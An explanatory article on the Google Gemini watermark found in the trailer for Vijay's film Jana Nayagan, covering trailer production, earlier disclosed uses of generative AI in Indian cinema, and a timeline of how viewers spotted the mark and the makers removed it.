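# The Google Gemini watermark in the trailer for Vijay's film Jana Nayagan

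## The film, its star and how a trailer is made

*Jana Nayagan* ("People's Hero") is a Tamil-language political action film. Its star, Vijay, is among the best-paid actors in India, and he made it as his last film before going into politics. The production company, KVN Productions, put the trailer online on the evening of Saturday 3 January 2026. Viewers spotted a small four-pointed star in one shot. Google's AI model Gemini puts this mark in the bottom right corner of the images it makes. The makers replaced the trailer, and people argued over what the mark proved and whether such an expensive film should contain an AI-generated image. The argument resumed in July, when the film reached cinemas and critics attacked its AI images.

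### Vijay's last film

C. Joseph Vijay made his career in the Tamil film industry, based in Chennai, the capital of the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Fans call him Thalapathy, "commander". On 2 February 2024 he announced that he would enter politics once he had finished the two films he still owed. *Jana Nayagan*, his 69th in a leading role, was the second of them, and the marketing heavily emphasised that it was his last film before politics. A week before the trailer came out, more than 100,000 people filled a stadium in Kuala Lumpur for the soundtrack launch. The Hollywood Reporter India's *Vijay's 'Jana Nayagan' Trailer Draws Record Views* (2026) reported close to a million views in the trailer's first half hour. By the time the film opened, Vijay was Chief Minister of Tamil Nadu, and supporters of his party put up banners and let off fireworks at the theatres, according to ANI's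 *TVK Cadres Celebrate Vijay's Final Film 'Jananayagan' Release* (2026).

H. Vinoth wrote and directed the film. Venkat K. Narayana produced it through KVN Productions, a Bengaluru company that had not made a Tamil film before. Pradeep E. Ragav edited it, and Monesh H was the visual effects supervisor, responsible for every shot that artists alter or build after filming. The story is partly a remake of the 2023 Telugu film *Bhagavanth Kesari*, and viewers of the trailer argued about that as well as the watermark.

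Vinoth began filming in Chennai in October 2024 and finished in August 2025. KVN planned to release the film that October, then moved it to 9 January 2026, in time for Pongal, the Tamil harvest festival. The Central Board of Film Certification (CBFC) must certify a film before Indian cinemas can show it, and KVN applied on 18 December. The board's examining committee asked for cuts and recommended a UA 16+ certificate, which advises parental guidance for viewers under sixteen. According to Verdictum's *Madras High Court Allows 'Jana Nayagan' Producer To Withdraw Case*, KVN made the cuts, and by 29 December the board had verified them and said the certificate would follow. It had not arrived by the evening of 3 January, when KVN was still working towards a release six days later. A dispute over the certificate then kept the film out of cinemas for six months.

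Telangana Today reported that the team had completed all work on the film by the time it went to the board. If so, the effects were finished sixteen days before the trailer appeared, and whoever assembled the trailer could in principle have used final shots throughout.

What the film cost is much less certain. Indian trade papers give budgets in crores. A crore is ten million, so ₹1 crore is ten million rupees, or a little over $100,000 at the mid-2026 rate of about 94 rupees to the dollar. The published estimates run from ₹300 crore to ₹500 crore, roughly $32 million to $53 million:

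| Estimate | In dollars | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| ₹300 crore | about $32 million | Pratidin Time's *Thalapathy Vijay's Jana Nayagan* |
| ₹380 crore | about $40 million | Deccan Chronicle's *Jana Nayagan Actors' Remuneration* |
| ₹500 crore | about $53 million | Ali, in *'Jana Nayagan' Producer K Venkat Narayana on Vijay* |

The highest figure also came up when KVN sued the board. The judges told the company that it could not seek relief by citing its ₹500 crore investment, according to NDTV's *Jana Nayagan Team Can't Seek Relief Citing Rs 500 Crore Investment*. KVN had some reason to quote a large number, since it was arguing that delay was ruinous. The figure is also hard to reconcile with a trade press report, Joy's *From 'Toxic' to 'Peddi,' 'KD The Devil'*, which put KVN's total investment in three big films, including this one, at ₹1,000 crore and repeated a rumour that one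 of the other two had passed ₹600 crore. If *Jana Nayagan* cost ₹500 crore, that total and the rumour cannot both be right.

Filmibeat's *Jana Nayagan Budget, Cast Salary REVEALED* breaks down the middle estimate, giving ₹220 crore to Vijay, ₹25 crore to Vinoth, ₹48 crore to the shoot, ₹15 crore to sets and ₹5 crore (about $530,000) to computer graphics. By those figures, Vijay's fee took 58 per cent of the budget and the graphics a little over 1 per cent. The figures are not solid, because Filmibeat took them from an account on X and the listed items fall nearly ₹40 crore short of the total. Deccan Chronicle printed the same fees as "industry estimates", so its report is probably not an independent check.

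### One shot, made three ways

Visual effects (VFX) means all the work that alters or adds to filmed images after the shoot. The arguments over the trailer were about two kinds of VFX that viewers easily confuse, computer-generated imagery and generative AI. Suppose a director wants two seconds of a warship burning at sea at night. Films normally run at 24 frames a second, so the shot needs 48 images.

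Compositing is the oldest of the three methods. A crew films a real ship at anchor and films flames against a black background on another day. An artist then lays the flames over the ship, darkens the sky and paints out the harbour, but most of the final image is still filmed footage.

With computer-generated imagery (CGI), artists build the ship's hull in software as a three-dimensional model, add rust and paint, place a virtual camera and lights, and simulate how the fire and water move. The computer then calculates, or renders, each frame. The effects artist Yugandhar T told Joy that fire and water are the most expensive things to simulate in commercial action films.

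This work can be very slow. In befores & afters' *This preview for the new S. S. Rajamouli film 'Varanasi'* (2025), the effects supervisor Srinivas Mohan describes making a three-minute announcement video for another Indian film. The team started with black-and-white animatics, rough moving storyboards that fix the camera and the setting, and then built ten shots entirely in CGI and three more around footage of the lead actor. Single frames often took more than 20 hours to render, and some shots went through over 90 versions. Mohan had planned on three months, but the job took almost a year. At 20 hours a frame, the two seconds of burning warship would keep one computer busy for 40 days, which is why studios spread the work over many machines. *Varanasi* is an extreme case because the director wanted photographic realism in extreme slow motion. Mohan also stressed that the team had used no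 AI.

Generative AI is software that produces new images, video, sound or text from a written or visual instruction. To make the warship this way, an artist types a description into Gemini or a similar program and gets a still picture in well under a minute. To add movement, the artist can feed the still to a program that generates video, or have the editing software zoom in on it slowly for two seconds. Because nobody has built a model of the ship that can be turned around, a director who wants the same vessel from a little further left has to wait while the artist asks the program again and hopes the new ship matches the old one.

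Yugandhar was referring to this weakness when he told Joy that AI is cheaper but hard to control, and good for "a frame or two" but not for entire sequences. This is a serious limit in a feature film but a much smaller one in a trailer, where shots pass almost too quickly for the viewer to take in.

### From the first cut to the upload

Trailer editing has become a separate trade in India over roughly the past decade. Menon (2025), in *The Exact Science of Cutting Trailers*, describes Mumbai companies with 30 or more editors, and a Hindi film, *Deva*, whose trailer took 21 editors and hundreds of variations. Fees range from around ₹5 lakh (half a million rupees, some $5,300) to several crores. The producers may take the opening from one editor's version, the hero's entrance from a second and the action montage from a third. So although Pradeep E. Ragav is credited as the editor of *Jana Nayagan*,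 its trailer may have been cut by others, and trailer editors are seldom credited.

Trailer editors start by choosing shots. Anoop Vilakkadan, a freelance trailer editor, told Menon that the work begins months before release and that the trailer is sometimes ready before the film's own edit is locked, meaning fixed shot by shot. His working rule is that no shot should stay on screen for more than two to three seconds. In Mental Floss' *14 Secrets of Movie Trailer Editors*, American and British editors also describe starting early. They work from rough cuts full of green screens and unfinished effects, and ask the studio to first finish any effects the trailer needs.

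Until an effect is finished, editors use a placeholder shot, known in the effects trade as a "temp", which they mean to replace before release. It might be a storyboard drawing, a clip from another film or a crude composite. Since about 2023 it might equally be an AI image, which looks far more finished than a drawing and costs almost nothing. This is the first point at which a Gemini image can get into a trailer. Dinur writes in *Post Production* that the editors should send the effects team the temp and a clean copy of the edit, so that the artists can see what the shot is supposed to do. The artists then make the finished effect, which replaces the temp.

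Some buyers have rules about this use of AI. In guidance from August 2025, Netflix asked its production partners to confirm several points, including that AI-generated material is "temporary and not part of the final deliverables". Tubefilter (2025) read that as a ban on AI images in finished work. TV Tech's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes softer wording, under which a partner who cannot confirm every point has to go back to Netflix and may need written approval. The guidance did not bind KVN, which was making a film for cinemas, but it shows that a large buyer had already considered AI placeholders and wanted them removed from the finished work.

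The second stage at which an AI image can enter a trailer is visual effects, where it may be intended for the final version. Producers usually divide the work among several outside companies, and the artists charge by the frame. Nilesh Tarle, whose studio worked on another KVN film, told Joy that about 110 artists spent three months on a few minutes of it. Yugandhar estimated that an ordinary action film needs at least three to four months of effects work. A company short of time could generate a background, or a whole two-second shot, and deliver it as final. The finishing editor, who assembles the full-quality version, could do the same. RedShark News' *Do you really know what online editing is* estimates that this editor can handle 15 to 25 per cent of the shots marked for effects without sending them out, for example by replacing a sky or painting out a stunt wire.

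That assembly is called the conform. Editors cut with small, compressed copies of the footage, and in the conform somebody replaces each copy with the full-quality original. Netflix's *VFX Best Practices* tells productions to keep the working copies out of the conform. Somebody should notice a forgotten placeholder at this stage, because there is no original to replace it with. They won't notice it if the AI picture has been filed among the finished shots, and there are many chances for that mistake when a trailer combines several editors' cuts.

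The next step is colour grading, in which a colourist adjusts brightness and colour so that shots from different parts of the film look right side by side. Lynette Duensing, who grades trailers in Los Angeles, explained in Color & Coffee's *How A Senior Colorist Shapes Trailers Before The Film Is Locked* that she often works before the film has its final grade, with effects still incomplete and the trailer due out the following week. She said that colourists examine effects shots closely because they know people online will go through the trailer frame by frame. Grading would not remove the Gemini star from the corner of the picture, but it gives a colourist the chance to spot it on a good screen. Simply enlarging the shot would have removed the star by pushing it out of the frame. Trailer editors already zoom in this way when they need to hide a gun from the American ratings board.

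After the grade and the sound mix, the finishing team exports the trailer as a master file and somebody checks it, though the checks vary. Mocean, an American trailer company, advertises technical checks against platform specifications, display standards and audio requirements, and a file with a Gemini star in the corner could pass all of those. Netflix has its checkers watch the picture for microphones, tape marks and crew members accidentally left in shot. Netflix's *VFX Shot Number* requires the production to replace any shot with leftover text, such as a file name or a shot number, unless the text is there on purpose. A Gemini star is not text, but it is the same sort of fault, and a checker working to that standard should stop it.

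The editor, effects supervisor, colourist and final checker would normally each have had a chance to see the mark before the upload, as would the director and producer when they approved the trailer. But it would have appeared in a corner for two or three seconds at a time, while they were presumably watching Vijay. The *Jana Nayagan* trailer was released in Tamil, Telugu and Hindi versions, and a mark missed in any footage they share would appear in all of them.

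## AI in Indian films before January 2026

Indian film-makers had been using generative AI openly for two years when the *Jana Nayagan* trailer appeared, and one of the best-known examples was Vijay's previous film. In 2024 composers and directors used AI to recreate dead performers, named them, and said the families had agreed. In the summer of 2025 a studio used it to change the ending of a well-loved film, despite protests from the director and star. Soon afterwards producers began to advertise whole productions as made by AI. These cases caused different arguments, but in all of them somebody involved told the public about the AI.

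### Dead performers and their families' permission

Playback singers record most Indian film songs, and the actors mime to their voices on screen. In January 2024 the composer A. R. Rahman released "Thimiri Yezhuda", a song for the Tamil film *Lal Salaam*, which features the star Rajinikanth. Rahman used AI to recreate the voices of two dead singers, Shahul Hameed, who died in 1997, and Bamba Bakya, who died in 2022. Both had worked with Rahman and were credited on the song.

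To recreate a dead singer's voice, an engineer trains a voice model on the singer's old recordings until it can reproduce their tone. Usually another person then sings the new song, and the software keeps the melody, words and timing of that performance but changes the tone to the dead singer's.

The record label, Sony Music South, announced the AI voices itself. Udayavani's *Took permission, sent deserving remuneration* (2024) quotes its post, which credited the voice models to Timeless Voices and called the song the industry's first revival of a late legend's voice. Rahman shared the post on 29 January and added that his team had asked both families for permission and paid them, but he did not say how much.

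Some people still disliked the reliance on AI to bring back the dead, Onmanorama (2024) reported, and others thought it would leave less work for today's singers. Permission from the families does not address the complaint about work, because the families would not be the ones losing it. If a living singer records the guide performance, that singer does get work, though the famous singer gets the credit.

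Film Companion's *We Took Permission From Their Families* asked whether it is ethical to make commercial use of dead artists whose own consent is doubtful. Hameed's consent is especially doubtful because he died decades before this software existed and can hardly have left instructions about it. A family can license a singer's voice, but it can only guess what the singer would have wanted.

Storyboard18's *AR Rahman uses AI tool to recreate voices of iconic singers* reported that companies in MAI Group, a technology business, planned to sue Rahman for using their software without authorisation. Consent from both families would not rule out such a claim.

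Rahman told the news agency PTI that a composer should use the technique only when the song really needs it and with proper permission, not as a gimmick. Singh wrote up the interview for the British weekly Eastern Eye.

Vijay's *The Greatest of All Time*, which opened on 5 September 2024, also used AI for a face. The director, Venkat Prabhu, wanted a cameo from Vijayakanth, a Tamil actor and politician who had died the previous December. According to MovieCrow's *The Greatest of All Time* (2024), Vijay got his big break at 19 in a 1993 film in which he starred with Vijayakanth.

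Vijayakanth's widow, Premalatha, revealed in an interview almost five months before the release that Venkat Prabhu had asked her permission to use an AI-generated Vijayakanth in the film. The South First's *AI-generated Vijayakanth to regale audiences in Vijay’s ‘GOAT’* (2024) reported the interview that April. According to Pinkvilla, Venkat Prabhu had come to the house several times and Vijay intended to visit after the coming election. Premalatha said that her husband would not have refused Vijay, and that she and her sons would decide in the same spirit.

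By August the family had agreed. MovieCrow's *Team The Greatest Of All Time Expresses Gratitude to Vijaykanth's Family* (2024) reported on 20 August that Vijay, Venkat Prabhu and the producer, Archana Kalpathi, had publicly thanked them. The visit also had a political side, since Premalatha was general secretary of her late husband's party and, as The South First noted, Vijay was about to unveil the flag of his own. None of this shows what Vijayakanth himself would have wanted, but it is hard to see what more the makers could have done. They asked the family before making the scene public, waited for an answer and thanked them by name.

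The film also recreated a dead singer's voice. Bhavatharini, the sister of its composer, Yuvan Shankar Raja, died in January 2024. That June the makers released "Chinna Chinna Kangal", a duet between Vijay and an AI recreation of her voice, and Yuvan spoke openly about how they had made it. Unlike Rahman, who had to approach a stranger's family, Yuvan was both the composer asking to use the voice and a member of the family being asked.

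A less noticed use of AI in the film involved Vijay himself, who could consent to it. He plays both a spy and the spy's son, and the son had to look decades younger than Vijay, who was 50. MovieCrow reported that the makers were using AI "and other technological advancements" for the younger face. That wording does not make clear how much of the face came from generative AI and how much from CGI, and viewers could not tell by watching.

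*Jana Nayagan* had a different director and producer, so the earlier film is not evidence of how KVN's team worked. But the earlier film was also a big Tamil film starring Vijay, and its makers discussed their use of AI months before its release. It came out sixteen months before the trailer with the Gemini watermark.

### A new ending for *Raanjhanaa*

*Raanjhanaa* is a 2013 Hindi film about unrequited love in which the hero, Kundan, played by the Tamil star Dhanush, dies at the end. In July 2025 it emerged that the studio Eros International would re-release the film in cinemas on 1 August, with a happy ending made with AI for the Tamil version, *Ambikapathy*. In the new ending Kundan wakes up in his hospital bed, according to The Hollywood Reporter India's *Dhanush Criticises Altered 'Raanjhanaa' Climax* (2025), and clips of the scene spread widely on social media on the day of release.

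Eros openly used AI to change the ending of *Raanjhanaa*. It advertised the new ending on the posters, as India Today NE's *Raanjhanaa’s AI-edited ending causes uproar; director Aanand L Rai dissociates from re-release* reported. But it had apparently not told the people who made the film. Aanand L. Rai, the director and co-producer, said he found out from an announcement on social media.

Rai objected on grounds of authorship. The South First's *Anand L Rai upset over AI ending in Tamil version of ‘Raanjhanaa’* (2025) quoted him telling PTI that he wanted nothing to do with a "reckless and dystopian experiment". He was heartbroken at a future in which a film-maker's intentions were disposable. The Hollywood Reporter India's *Aanand L Rai On AI-Altered Ending of 'Raanjhanaa'* asked readers to imagine a *Titanic* in which the ship hits the iceberg and both lovers survive. The comparison is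 fair, because a tragedy depends on its ending, and a studio that reverses the ending changes what the rest of the film is about.

After the release, Dhanush said in his own statement that the new ending had stripped the film of its soul and that Eros had gone ahead "despite my clear objection", as quoted in The South First's *‘Use of Al to alter films is deeply concerning’* (2025). Eros disputed this, telling the press that it had contacted him about the changes and that he had made no formal objection before the release, according to NDTV's *After Dhanush Attacks Raanjhanaa AI-Edited Ending, Eros Says Actor Raised No Objection* (2025). Both accounts could be true, since Dhanush may have objected in conversation but not in writing. Even by Eros's account, though, he had not agreed to the changes.

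Eros's chief executive, Pradeep Dwivedi, called Rai's claims factually incorrect and legally unfounded, The Free Press Journal reported, and described the ending as a creative reimagining that did not replace the original. The company also maintained that the new ending was optional and clearly marked, according to Homegrown's *The Death Of Creative Autonomy?*. Viewers did have a choice, since the 2013 film still exists and nobody had to buy a ticket for the new version. But that does little for Dhanush, whose character appeared in a scene he said he had never agreed to.

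Eros probably had a stronger legal position than Rai. India's Copyright Act lets an author object to a distortion that damages the author's honour or reputation, but it treats the producer as the author of a film. Rai was a co-producer as well as the director, which complicates the question. The Act also lets performers object to distortions of their performances that harm their reputation, so Dhanush may have had a better case than Rai.

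Many people liked the change, and fans celebrated online when they heard that Kundan would live. Open's *Raanjhanaa’s AI re-release ignites debate over creative rights* quotes one viral comment, "My Kundan is alive". Viewers had been told about the AI in advance, so they were not deceived. The anger came from the people whose work Eros had changed and their supporters, and the disclosure did nothing to address their main complaint.

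### Productions sold on AI

On 19 August 2025, less than three weeks after the *Raanjhanaa* re-release, the producer Vikram Malhotra's company, Abundantia Entertainment, and Collective Media Network announced *Chiranjeevi Hanuman – The Eternal*, a film whose main attraction was that AI would make it. It tells the story of Hanuman, the Hindu god who helps Rama in the *Ramayana* epic. The Hollywood Reporter India's *'Chiranjeevi Hanuman* repeated the description of it as India's first AI-generated feature for cinemas and said it was due in 2026 on Hanuman Jayanti, the festival of the god's birth. IANS's *AI-generated mythological drama ‘Chiranjeevi Hanuman* reported that more than 50 engineers were working on it with cultural scholars and literary experts.

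Abundantia's announcement called the film "Made-In-AI" and "Made-In-India". The director Vikramaditya Motwane shared it on Instagram and asked who needed writers and directors any more. NDTV quotes Anurag Kashyap, another prominent Hindi director, as writing that shame was not enough and that Vijay Subramaniam, one of the film's producers, belonged in the gutter.

Kashyap singled out Subramaniam because he runs Collective Artists Network, a talent agency, which earns its money by finding work for artists. Eastern Eye's *Anurag Kashyap brands 'Chiranjeevi Hanuman' AI film a betrayal of artists* reported that Kashyap accused Subramaniam of betraying the artists his own agency represented. This is a stronger argument than a general dislike of AI, because an agent who also produces films without actors has an interest in the success of something his clients fear, whatever his intentions.

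The dispute was about work. Consent was hardly an issue, because the *Ramayana* has no living author and the producers had not announced plans to use a dead star's face. In October they partly answered Motwane by hiring a director. ANI's *National Award winner Rajesh Mapuskar to direct AI-driven film 'Chiranjeevi Hanuman-The Eternal'* (2025) reported the appointment of a film-maker with an established career in live action, so a person would evidently be in charge of the shots in the "Made-In-AI" film.

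Collective released a series first. *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh* retells the Sanskrit epic the Mahabharata in 100 episodes. Its broadcaster, JioStar (2025), billed it as India's first AI-powered premium entertainment series. It began on the streaming service JioHotstar on 25 October and on the television channel Star Plus the next day. *AI meets mythology* (Moniz, 2025) describes it as an AI-powered animated production with no traditional human actors in the leading roles.

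Moniz reported 6.5 million video views on the first day and a reach more than twice the platform's average, and JioHotstar counted 26.5 million views in a little over two weeks. These are the platform's own figures, and they count views, so a person who watched ten episodes may be counted ten times. They still suggest that an AI label did not put off a mass audience, at least for mythology in an animated style, where viewers don't expect real footage. Neither company seems to have published a budget. The closest available figure is Collective's target of a 60 to 70 per cent cost saving, which appears on the stock-market site NiftyTrader.

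The state broadcaster, Prasar Bharati, was also using AI to attract viewers two months before the *Jana Nayagan* trailer. It arranged for Collective's AI-made *Mahabharat* to appear on its streaming service, WAVES, on 25 October, the same day as the JioHotstar launch. The series would then run on the national channel Doordarshan on Sunday mornings from 2 November, according to Raghunatha (2025), in *Mahabharat series returns in AI format on Doordarshan*. This was a prominent place for the technology because Doordarshan's earlier *Mahabharat* was one of the most popular series in Indian television history. In The Hitavada's *AI-reimagined Mahabharat to debut on Prasar Bharti’s WAVES OTT* (2025), the broadcaster's chief executive presented the AI version as a union of development and heritage.

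*Chiranjeevi Hanuman* progressed more slowly. C21Media (2026) still described it as in development in February 2026, about six weeks before the festival. The same report said that Abundantia and the software company InVideo had formed a partnership, with plans to make five "AI-driven" films over three years and invest about $11 million (₹100 crore). If all of that went into the five films, each would cost around ₹20 crore, less than Vinoth's reported fee for directing *Jana Nayagan*.

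The film then missed its release date. Aaglave reported in *Mythological Slates Expand* that the music and the edit were unfinished, and that the producers now planned to release it later in 2026, after the first part of *Ramayana*, a star-led epic due at Diwali in November. It seems not to have been released by the start of December. The delay shows that AI doesn't necessarily make a feature film quick to produce, because someone still has to choose the images, edit them together and write the score.

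The producers also became less consistent about advertising the AI. Filmfare Middle East's *FIRST LOOK OF CHIRANJEEVI HANUMAN* names the director and four producers and praises the film's ambition, but doesn't mention AI. One promotional notice is weak evidence of a change of plan. Still, it contrasts sharply with the "Made-In-AI" label, and a reader who saw only this notice would have no reason to think the film unusual.

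### A mark instead of an announcement

Viewers learned of the AI use in the *Jana Nayagan* trailer from the Gemini star in the image. KVN had not presented the trailer as AI work, and no composer, relative or poster had prepared them for it. The makers of *Lal Salaam* and *The Greatest of All Time* had been able to explain their use of AI before or as the public heard the result. Eros had chosen when to announce its new ending, while KVN had to respond after viewers had drawn their own conclusions.

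The complaint about Jana Nayagan was also different. Viewers had assumed that a camera crew and effects artists made the trailer, but the watermark indicated that at least one image had come from Gemini. Nobody said that the shot used a dead man's face or changed another director's film.

The Jana Nayagan trailer may not have been the first time an Indian film-maker used AI without saying so. People know about the earlier cases because somebody talked about them. A production that used AI without disclosing it would leave no evidence unless the tool had marked the image and nobody had removed the mark. In January 2026, viewers were able to catch such a production for the first time.

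## How the watermark was found and removed, 3 to 5 January 2026

KVN released the trailer, which runs for 2 minutes and 52 seconds, on YouTube in Tamil, Telugu and Hindi at 6.45 pm Indian time on Saturday 3 January. In Chennai and Madurai, fans gathered outside cinemas and poured milk over posters and cut-outs of Vijay, a ritual borrowed from temple worship, according to ThePrint's *Trailer of Vijay-starrer ‘Jana Nayagan’ releases to fan frenzy* (2026). At 10.17 pm The Hollywood Reporter India was covering the view counts and the rumours of a remake, but did not mention a watermark. At least one viewer had found the watermark by 12.30 am.

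### The first posts

That viewer's post on X is the best evidence of the timing. Odisha TV's *Vijay's Jana Nayagan trailer faces backlash over Bhagavanth Kesari comparisons* quotes the post, which placed the logo in the bottom right corner, 24 seconds into the trailer. The viewer included the time, 12.30 am on Sunday, expecting that the makers might soon change the video or take it down. If that was Indian time, the watermark stayed online for at least five and three-quarter hours.

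Other people may have found the watermark earlier. LatestLY (2026) and two NDTV reports together reproduce five posts about the logo dated 3 January. In one, a user asks whether the makers had really used Gemini or shown the logo by mistake. Another uses the film's Hindi title, *Jan Neta*, which suggests that the Hindi version of the trailer carried the mark too.

The dates on these posts are inexact. KVN's post about the trailer's views "in 6 hours" is also dated 3 January, although six hours after the release it was 12.45 am on 4 January in India. The news sites may be showing Greenwich time, which is five and a half hours behind Indian time. If so, a post dated 3 January could have gone up as late as 5.30 am on Sunday 4 January in India.

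Nobody seems to have established who saw the mark first. *Did The Jana Nayagan Trailer Really Feature A Gemini AI Logo?* (Filmi Rangeela, 2026), reposted from the entertainment site Koimoi, credits an unnamed X user who shared a clip of the shot, after which many others checked the same timestamp. *'Jana Nayagan' Trailer Uses Gemini AI Footage* (Kanchwala, 2026) singles out the account @Varma_Tweetz, whose series of frames went viral.

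Some users evidently copied each other. One long complaint about "Using Google Gemini AI shots" appears under one account in LatestLY and under a different one in Kanchwala, so fewer people found the mark themselves than posted about it. At least two posts gave the exact second and tagged KVN's account, which made it easy for the company to find the shot.

### Gone by Sunday morning

The earliest timestamped news report is 123telugu's *Jana Nayagan Trailer Controversy* (2026), published at 7.00 am on Sunday. It describes the watermark as still there and leaves open how the makers will respond. At 10.09 am, Sharma (2026) reported in *Internet Spots Google Gemini AI Logo In Thalapathy Vijay’s Jana Nayagan Trailer* that the logo was no longer visible.

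The watermark probably disappeared between 12.30 am and 10.09 am, roughly six to fifteen hours after the release. KVN may have changed the trailer between seven and ten o'clock, but this narrower estimate is less certain because the 123telugu writer may not have checked the video again just before publishing. Republic World's *Jana Nayagan* (2026), published at 11.36 am, did not mention the removal, though Sharma had reported it well before then.

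The trailer had 53.5 million views in its first six hours, 31.8 million on YouTube and 21.7 million on Instagram, according to KVN's figures, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Jana Nayagan* (2026). The reported total for the first 24 hours is 83.7 million across the three languages. If the two totals cover the same platforms, nearly two thirds of the first day's views came in the first six hours. The mark was on the YouTube trailer for almost all of that time. It may not have been visible on Instagram, because a version cropped for phones could have lost the corner of the picture. Most viewers presumably did not notice it.

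Other outlets reported much lower figures. Bollywood Hungama gave 30 million views in 24 hours, and Deccan Herald's *'Rookie Mistake'* gave 37 million in just under 48. Kerala Kaumudi's *Pongal clash intensifies; Parasakthi trailer trumps Vijay's Jananayagan to script new record* (2026) reported 39 million YouTube views in 24 hours, a million fewer than the trailer for *Parasakthi*, another Tamil film due out that week. The most likely explanation is that the 83.7 million includes Instagram views and the lower figures don't. That would also explain why both films could claim the record for a Tamil trailer.

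People kept sharing the watermark after it was removed, because viewers had already saved screenshots and screen recordings. The Nepali newspaper Kantipur's *Controversy after the AI logo was seen in the trailer* (2026) reported on Sunday that the logo was gone from the official trailer but the old clip was still spreading. By Monday morning, Gemini was a trending topic, according to Storyboard18's *Google Gemini watermark sparks online backlash* (2026).

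### What the shot showed

The watermark, a four-pointed star, appeared in the bottom right corner of a shot of somebody loading a gun, about 23 seconds into the trailer. The shot was part of a montage with a monologue playing over it. The most specific description is in The Virtual Assist's *Gemini AI watermark makes controversy in the ‘Jana Nayagan’ trailer* (2026), a blog post by an effects compositor, who calls it a simple close-up of hands loading a shotgun. Onmanorama's *'Did they forget to crop it?’* doesn't mention the gun but places the mark between the 23rd and 24th seconds.

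The reports differ on nearly every other detail:

| Report | Weapon | Who holds it | How long the mark is visible | Film's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123telugu | machine gun | a man | briefly | not given |
| Sharma | machine gun | a man | briefly | ₹400 crore |
| Republic World | shotgun | a man | a "millisecond" | not given |
| LatestLY | shotgun | "someone" | briefly | ₹300 crore |
| Filmi Rangeela | shotgun | Vijay | a split second | not given |
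| Deccan Herald | shotgun | Vijay | not given | ₹400 crore |
| Storyboard18 | shotgun | a character | a single frame | ₹400 crore |
| Onmanorama | not given | not given | between 0:23 and 0:24 | ₹300 crore |
| The Virtual Assist | shotgun | only hands visible | a brief frame | ₹300 to 400 crore |

The gun was almost certainly a shotgun. Only two reports call it a machine gun, one from 123telugu and one by Sharma three hours later. They describe the shot in almost the same words, so one probably drew on the other or both used the same source. Sharma's own newspaper, The Free Press Journal, called it a shotgun in Kanchwala's article the next day.

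It is harder to say whether the hands are Vijay's. If the shot is a close-up of hands, as the compositor describes it, viewers could not see the person's face. The two outlets that name Vijay may have assumed it was him because the trailer was for his film. The more cautious wording, "a man" or "someone", fits the compositor's description better. The distinction matters because an AI-generated image of the star would be much more significant than one of a pair of hands.

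News outlets also disagree about whether the mark appeared in the gun shot at all. In one of its reports, NDTV (2026) placed it in a quick frame "right after" somebody cocks the shotgun, and Storyboard18 also wrote that it appeared after the loading scene. Most of the others, including Kantipur, put it in the shot of the gun being loaded.

The shot probably lasted longer than a single frame. A viewer could hardly recognise someone loading a gun from one frame, and Filmi Rangeela reported that the movement looked smoother and less natural than in the rest of the trailer, which nobody could judge from a still image. The single-frame claim may have begun because many people say "frame" when they mean "shot". Nor could the watermark have been on screen for only a millisecond, since a single frame lasts about 42 milliseconds at 24 frames a second.

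On the other hand, the viewer who posted at 12.30 am found the logo extremely hard to see even at quarter speed. At that speed, a mark lasting a full second would stay on screen for four. So the shot probably lasted about a second, and the mark may have been visible for only part of it, for instance if a slow zoom moved the corner of the picture out of view. YouTube's counter shows only whole seconds, so a mark near the end of 0:23 would also explain why one viewer wrote 0:24 and most others wrote 0:23.

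These reports don't establish which budget figure is correct, since none of them cites KVN or anyone else in a position to know, and both ₹300 crore and ₹400 crore fall within the range of published estimates. Many of the angry posts used the higher number, which made the mistake look worse.

### Whether the makers cut the shot

Most outlets reported that the makers had removed the logo. Deccan Chronicle wrote in *‘AI Making Filmmakers Lazy, Careless’* that they had hastily removed "the AI moment", which could mean the whole shot or just the logo. The preceding sentence, about an editor forgetting to remove a watermark, supports the second reading.

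The best evidence that the shot stayed in the trailer is a pair of screenshots in the other NDTV report (NDTV, 2026). One is captioned as showing the Gemini mark in the bottom right corner, and the other as showing the trailer without it. This comparison makes sense only if the picture is otherwise the same. NDTV also wrote that the makers had edited the trailer and removed the logo, and did not mention a missing shot.

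The running time also suggests, though less strongly, that the shot was kept. ThePrint gave the length as 2 minutes 52 seconds on the night of the release, and Deccan Herald gave the same length after the logo was gone. Cutting a one-second shot would normally have shortened the trailer by a second. But Deccan Herald may have copied the figure from an earlier report, or KVN could have replaced the shot with another of equal length.

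KVN probably kept the shot and hid the watermark, perhaps by blurring the corner, painting over it or enlarging the picture slightly to crop it out. If so, the image that viewers were complaining about stayed in the trailer.

The view counts suggest that the makers edited the existing videos rather than uploading new ones, although Storyboard18 wrote that they had "replaced" the trailer with a corrected version. A new upload starts from zero views, but the YouTube figures rose from 31.8 million after six hours to 39 million after 24. YouTube lets the owner of a video trim it or blur part of it without losing its views. *Jana Nayagan*, on the film site BRYME, also gives 3 January as the trailer's publication date on KVN's channel. This is weak evidence, because it was still 3 January in California, where YouTube is based, when the mark disappeared, so a new upload could have had the same date.

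### No explanation from KVN or Google

Sharma, Republic World and Kantipur all reported on Sunday that the makers had not responded. No statement about the shot has been found from KVN, Vinoth, the film's editor Pradeep E. Ragav, the visual effects supervisor Monesh H or Google. The edit shows that somebody with control of KVN's channel knew about the mark by Sunday morning and wanted it removed, but not who made the image or whether they meant it for the finished trailer.

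KVN was still publicising the trailer, and announced its six-hour view count at about the time the 12.30 am post went up. A promotional statement carried by Bollywood Hungama praised the trailer for raising expectations worldwide. The Hollywood Reporter India reported that Vinoth had recently answered another complaint, that the film was a remake, by asking people to wait until the first show had ended.

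The press offered guesses about why the watermark was left in. Deccan Chronicle wrote that the trailer editor had "apparently" forgotten to remove it. Storyboard18 pointed out that film-makers often use AI images as placeholders, and the compositor at The Virtual Assist suspected that somebody under time pressure had exported a quick visualisation or test by mistake. All of these are plausible, and a forgotten placeholder would fit the way editors assemble trailers, but none of the three sources cites anyone who worked on this one.

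On Tuesday, three days before the planned release, KVN went to the Madras High Court to get the film's certificate.

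## What a Gemini watermark shows about a shot

KVN and Google have not explained the shot, so the star is the best evidence of where the picture came from. It almost certainly means that somebody used Gemini to generate the image or alter a filmed one, but it does not show which, or whether anybody meant it to stay in the trailer. Google's rules on which images get the star offer a few more clues. SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, could offer more, and anyone with a Google account can check for it.

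### Which images had the star in January 2026

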